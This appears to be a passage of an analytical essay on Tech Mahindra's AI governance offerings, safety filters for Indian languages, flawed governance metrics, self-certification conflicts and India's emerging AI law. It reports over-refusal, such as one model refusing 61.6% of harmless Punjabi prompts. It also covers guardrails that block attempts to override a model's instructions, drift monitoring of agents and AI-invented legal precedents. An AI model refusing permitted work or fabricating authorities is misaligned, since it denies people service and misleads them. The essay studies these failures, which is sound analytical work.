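Malhotra's essay for Tech Mahindra describes an extension of VerifAI to groups of AI agents, in which a "master controller" recognises and manages agents that drift. He does not explain how the controller recognises drift, or whether it then corrects the agent, stops it or calls a person.

In a loan system, one agent might read payslips, another work out what the borrower can afford, and a third write the offer. If the first agent began to mistake annual salaries for monthly ones, the second would do its calculation correctly but with the wrong income, and the third would offer far too large a loan. A controller that tracked the average loan could detect the jump and halt all three agents before any offers went out.

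But if the payslip agent had made this mistake since its first day, a controller that learned what was normal from the agent's own record would not flag it. Someone would have to find the fault before release. There may be less time for that now, since Microsoft reports that Orion, Tech Mahindra's platform for building agents, has cut deployment from two or three weeks to less than one. Orion offers more than 200 ready-made agents, which may need less testing than new ones, but payslips still differ from client to client.

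### One question to a loan assistant

Tech Mahindra's separate *Guardrails Framework for AI* checks users' prompts and the model's responses with more than 25 ready-made validators. Clients can change these validators or add their own, and the framework logs every exchange. Tech Mahindra does not list the validators or explain how they relate to the 30 controls in VerifAI.

In an invented example, a farmer asks a lender's assistant, "Is mahine ki kisht nahin de paaya to kitna jurmana lagega?" ("If I can't pay this month's instalment, how much is the penalty?"). He includes his phone number. The correct penalty is 500 rupees.

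The input check removes the phone number before the input reaches the model. It could also block abuse or attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. It cannot detect that the farmer has two loans and has not said which one he means.

The model then gives the penalty as 50 rupees. It may have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but that doesn't help here because the question is harmless.

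The output check compares the 50 rupees with the lender's list of fees and blocks the reply. The lender would probably have to write this check itself, since a ready-made one would not include its fees. If the model gave the right penalty but added that a missed payment has no other consequences, the reply would pass because the number matches, even though a missed payment can damage the farmer's credit record.

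The log cannot protect the farmer at the time. But if he complains, staff could search it, find that 300 other customers received the same bad advice, and contact them. It could also reveal unfairness that no single reply shows, such as smaller loans for women. However, the lender now has to protect a large record of its customers' money troubles.

A loan officer would probably notice the missing warning if she saw the reply. But if the lender reviews one conversation in 100, she would see about three of the 300. Kunal Purohit, another Tech Mahindra executive, wrote in an article for the company that it keeps people involved in critical AI decisions, and that suppliers must filter out harmful output and immediately block malicious content.

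People miss errors too. In July 2026, India's Supreme Court set aside orders from a company-law tribunal and its appeals body because they relied on precedents that an AI had made up (Nadkarni, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). The fake rulings were attributed to the Supreme Court itself, yet neither the tribunal nor the appeals body caught them.

### Safety filters in Indian languages

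Checking a fee against a list is easy in any language, but recognising abuse or a dangerous request is harder. Several studies from 2026 tested how well current filters and models do this in Indian languages, though none tested Tech Mahindra's products.

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to detect harmful messages in English and ten Indian languages. They measured it with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a filter misses harmful messages or flags harmless ones. In Hindi it scored about 0.89, against 0.83 for an earlier filter, CultureGuard. It did slightly worse on harms specific to Indian culture, scoring 0.85 for users' messages and 0.83 for models' answers. It had no training in Maithili or Dogri, two of the languages on Indus's model card, and scored only 0.81 and 0.77 on users' messages in them. Much of the data came from Google Translate,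 so messages from real customers may be harder to classify.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that the filter never flagged a safe request in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that tests for excessive caution. But their percentages are possible only if 449 prompts were counted as unsafe and one as safe. XSTest normally has 250 safe prompts, so this looks like a labelling error, and the claim of no false alarms has almost no support.

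Customers also mix languages, often in the same sentence. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) paired each of 3,017 English texts with a Tamil-English version of the same meaning. Their system allowed each text, flagged it as hateful or sent it to a human reviewer. Its decisions on the two versions differed in 26.5% of pairs.

Mixing languages mostly made the system more cautious. It sent 29.7% of the mixed texts to reviewers, compared with 13.8% of the English ones, and wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless texts instead of 6.9%. It let through fewer hateful texts, 1.1% instead of 4.0%. A lender that had planned for 1,380 reviews per 10,000 messages would face 2,970. The researchers had trained the detector and set its thresholds on English alone, so a filter trained on mixed text might do better. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity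 Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) similarly warns that existing toxicity tools are useful for Hindi-English text but nobody should trust them blindly.

The models behind the filters are also inconsistent across languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, gave ten models the same 500 prompts in 12 South Asian languages and had GPT-4o grade the answers. A model's answers to a prompt received the same safety label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This measure is strict, because a single different label fails it, and some of the differences may be GPT-4o's grading errors. Hindi was among the better languages. One of the worst results was in Punjabi, where one version of Mistral refused 61.6% of harmless prompts.

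Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that 22 of the 61 model configurations they tested failed most often in English. Bengali was the only Indian language in their main test. A lender therefore needs to test the whole system on messages like those its customers write, including Hindi in Roman letters.

### Four measures

In the 2025 interview with Analytics Insight, Malhotra proposed that companies track four things: the share of their AI uses that they have classified by risk, bias metrics, the average time to detect and correct drift, and how often they pass regulatory audits. This is probably his most useful advice on governance, because a board can follow these numbers from year to year, unlike a principle such as fairness. But a company can do well on each measure while its AI system is harming people.

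Suppose a lender has 20 AI uses and has classified 19 of them, which gives a score of 95%. If the missing one is the loan assistant, which handles 90% of customers' conversations with AI, the lender has assessed the risks of only 10% of those conversations. The lender might also wrongly classify the assistant as low-risk because it only answers questions, even though customers use its answers to decide whether to pay.

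The measure of drift is also flawed because it leaves out faults that nobody has found, so the score can get much worse when the lender finds and fixes an old one. Suppose the lender found and fixed five cases last year, in 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours, for an average of 4 hours. If the assistant has also been quoting an old fee to Bhojpuri speakers for six months without anyone noticing, the average is still 4 hours. When someone finds and fixes that fault, after about 4,380 hours, the average jumps to 733 hours.

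The lender could partly solve this by planting faults in a test copy of the assistant. If staff plant 20 wrong fees and the monitoring finds 12, they know it misses many faults, which the average time would not show.

The other two measures depend heavily on who designs the test. A bias metric that compares men with women will not reveal unfair treatment of Dalits. An audit pass rate will be high if the audit is easy, and it may give a missing signature the same weight as a wrong interest rate.

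### Building and certifying the same system

According to Tech Mahindra, Purohit told clients at VerifAI's launch that it offered a framework for "assessing, auditing, and certifying" AI. Tech Mahindra has a conflict of interest when it audits a system it also built. A failed audit would delay its own project and might force it to redo the work, so it has a reason to choose easy tests or pass a doubtful result. Many clients would not notice, because they hired a supplier for expertise they lacked.

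Calling the result of Tech Mahindra's own tests a certificate is a problem because it suggests that someone without a stake has checked the work. Developers should still test their own work, and they often know its weak points best. Tech Mahindra also has a reason to test honestly, since a public failure would hurt its reputation.

*Responsible Generative AI Adoption for Enterprises*, an abstract by Malhotra and his colleague Vinod Radhakrishnan, recommends combining VerifAI with IBM's watsonx.governance, a platform for managing AI risks and compliance. Adding an outside tool reduces Tech Mahindra's conflict of interest a little, because the company does not control IBM's software. But whoever runs the software still picks the test questions and sets the pass mark, so the conflict remains if Tech Mahindra runs it. IBM is also a business partner of Tech Mahindra, and in IBM's testimonial *Tech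 Mahindra*, Tech Mahindra executive Hasit Trivedi endorses the platform.

Using different people would protect a client more than using different software. The client could pay another firm to write the test questions and keep them secret until the audit. Because of the cost, a small lender might do this only for systems that affect who gets a loan and on what terms.

India's central bank may push lenders in this direction. In June 2026 it published draft guidance on model risk. Nadkarni reports that the guidance would cover AI systems that banks and other lenders get from third parties. Lenders would then find it harder to leave this entirely to their suppliers.

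### Existing principles and foreign frameworks

On regulation, Malhotra first recommends privacy by design in the Analytics Insight interview, which means building privacy into a product from the start. He regards the DPDP Act, India's data protection law, as a strong foundation. He also wants "controlled innovation sandboxes", where companies can experiment under oversight. For the loan assistant, privacy by design might mean that the model never receives a phone number. A sandbox might be a trial with 200 volunteers in which staff check every answer before sending it.

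Malhotra does not say who would supervise the sandbox. If the company does, the sandbox is little more than careful testing, whereas a regulator could stop a trial that the company wanted to continue.

Malhotra draws on three foreign frameworks. He cites the OECD AI Principles for inclusive growth, transparency and human-centred values. Governments have agreed on these principles, but they do not bind companies. He adopts the risk levels of the EU AI Act, a binding law that sorts AI uses from minimal to unacceptable risk. He also takes four tasks from the AI Risk Management Framework by NIST, the US standards agency: govern, map, measure and manage.

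A framework such as the EU AI Act is much harder to enforce with software than to endorse. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes a test of common safety filters on violations drawn from the Act. Meta's LlamaGuard 2 had an average F1 score of 0.48, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 0.28 and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety 0.002. General filters check mainly for content such as hate and violence, so they easily miss a polite conversation about how to score citizens by their behaviour. A company that follows Malhotra's advice on the Act would need checks written for that law.

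Malhotra also said that India had already set up a "Responsible AI Committee" and should now focus on putting the principles into practice. It is unclear which body he meant. It cannot be the government's AI Governance and Economic Group. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) describes that group as newly formed in April 2026, months after the interview.

### India's move towards an AI law

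The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025, which also came out after the interview, were close to Malhotra's position. They set out principles and relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), the government saw no need at that stage for a law covering all sectors.

Officials have reportedly been stricter with developers that receive government support, telling those building models under the IndiaAI Mission to treat reducing bias as a core requirement before launch. This group includes Tech Mahindra, which has published no bias results for Indus. The instruction applies to government-backed models, so it would not cover a bank that builds its chatbot on a foreign model.

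The government moved towards AI legislation in 2026. In June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for a law specific to AI, on the grounds that the main IT law dates from 2000. In July the ministry's top official, S Krishnan, agreed that the time had probably come, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He said existing law had been adequate until then for problems such as deepfakes. The government had tightened the rules on deepfakes in February, giving online platforms three hours to remove AI-generated content once a court or competent authority flags it.

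On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports that the framework would focus on safety, security, skills and putting people first, and that industry would play a key role in regulation. Companies understand their systems better than officials do, but if they help to write the rules and also judge their own compliance, the conflict of interest in VerifAI's certificates could be repeated on a national scale.

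Two weeks later, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). By 6 December the consultation paper was late, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

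Malhotra does not appear to have said publicly whether India should have a binding AI law. His praise for the EU AI Act does not show that he wants one, because a company can use the Act's risk categories without wanting India to adopt its duties and fines.
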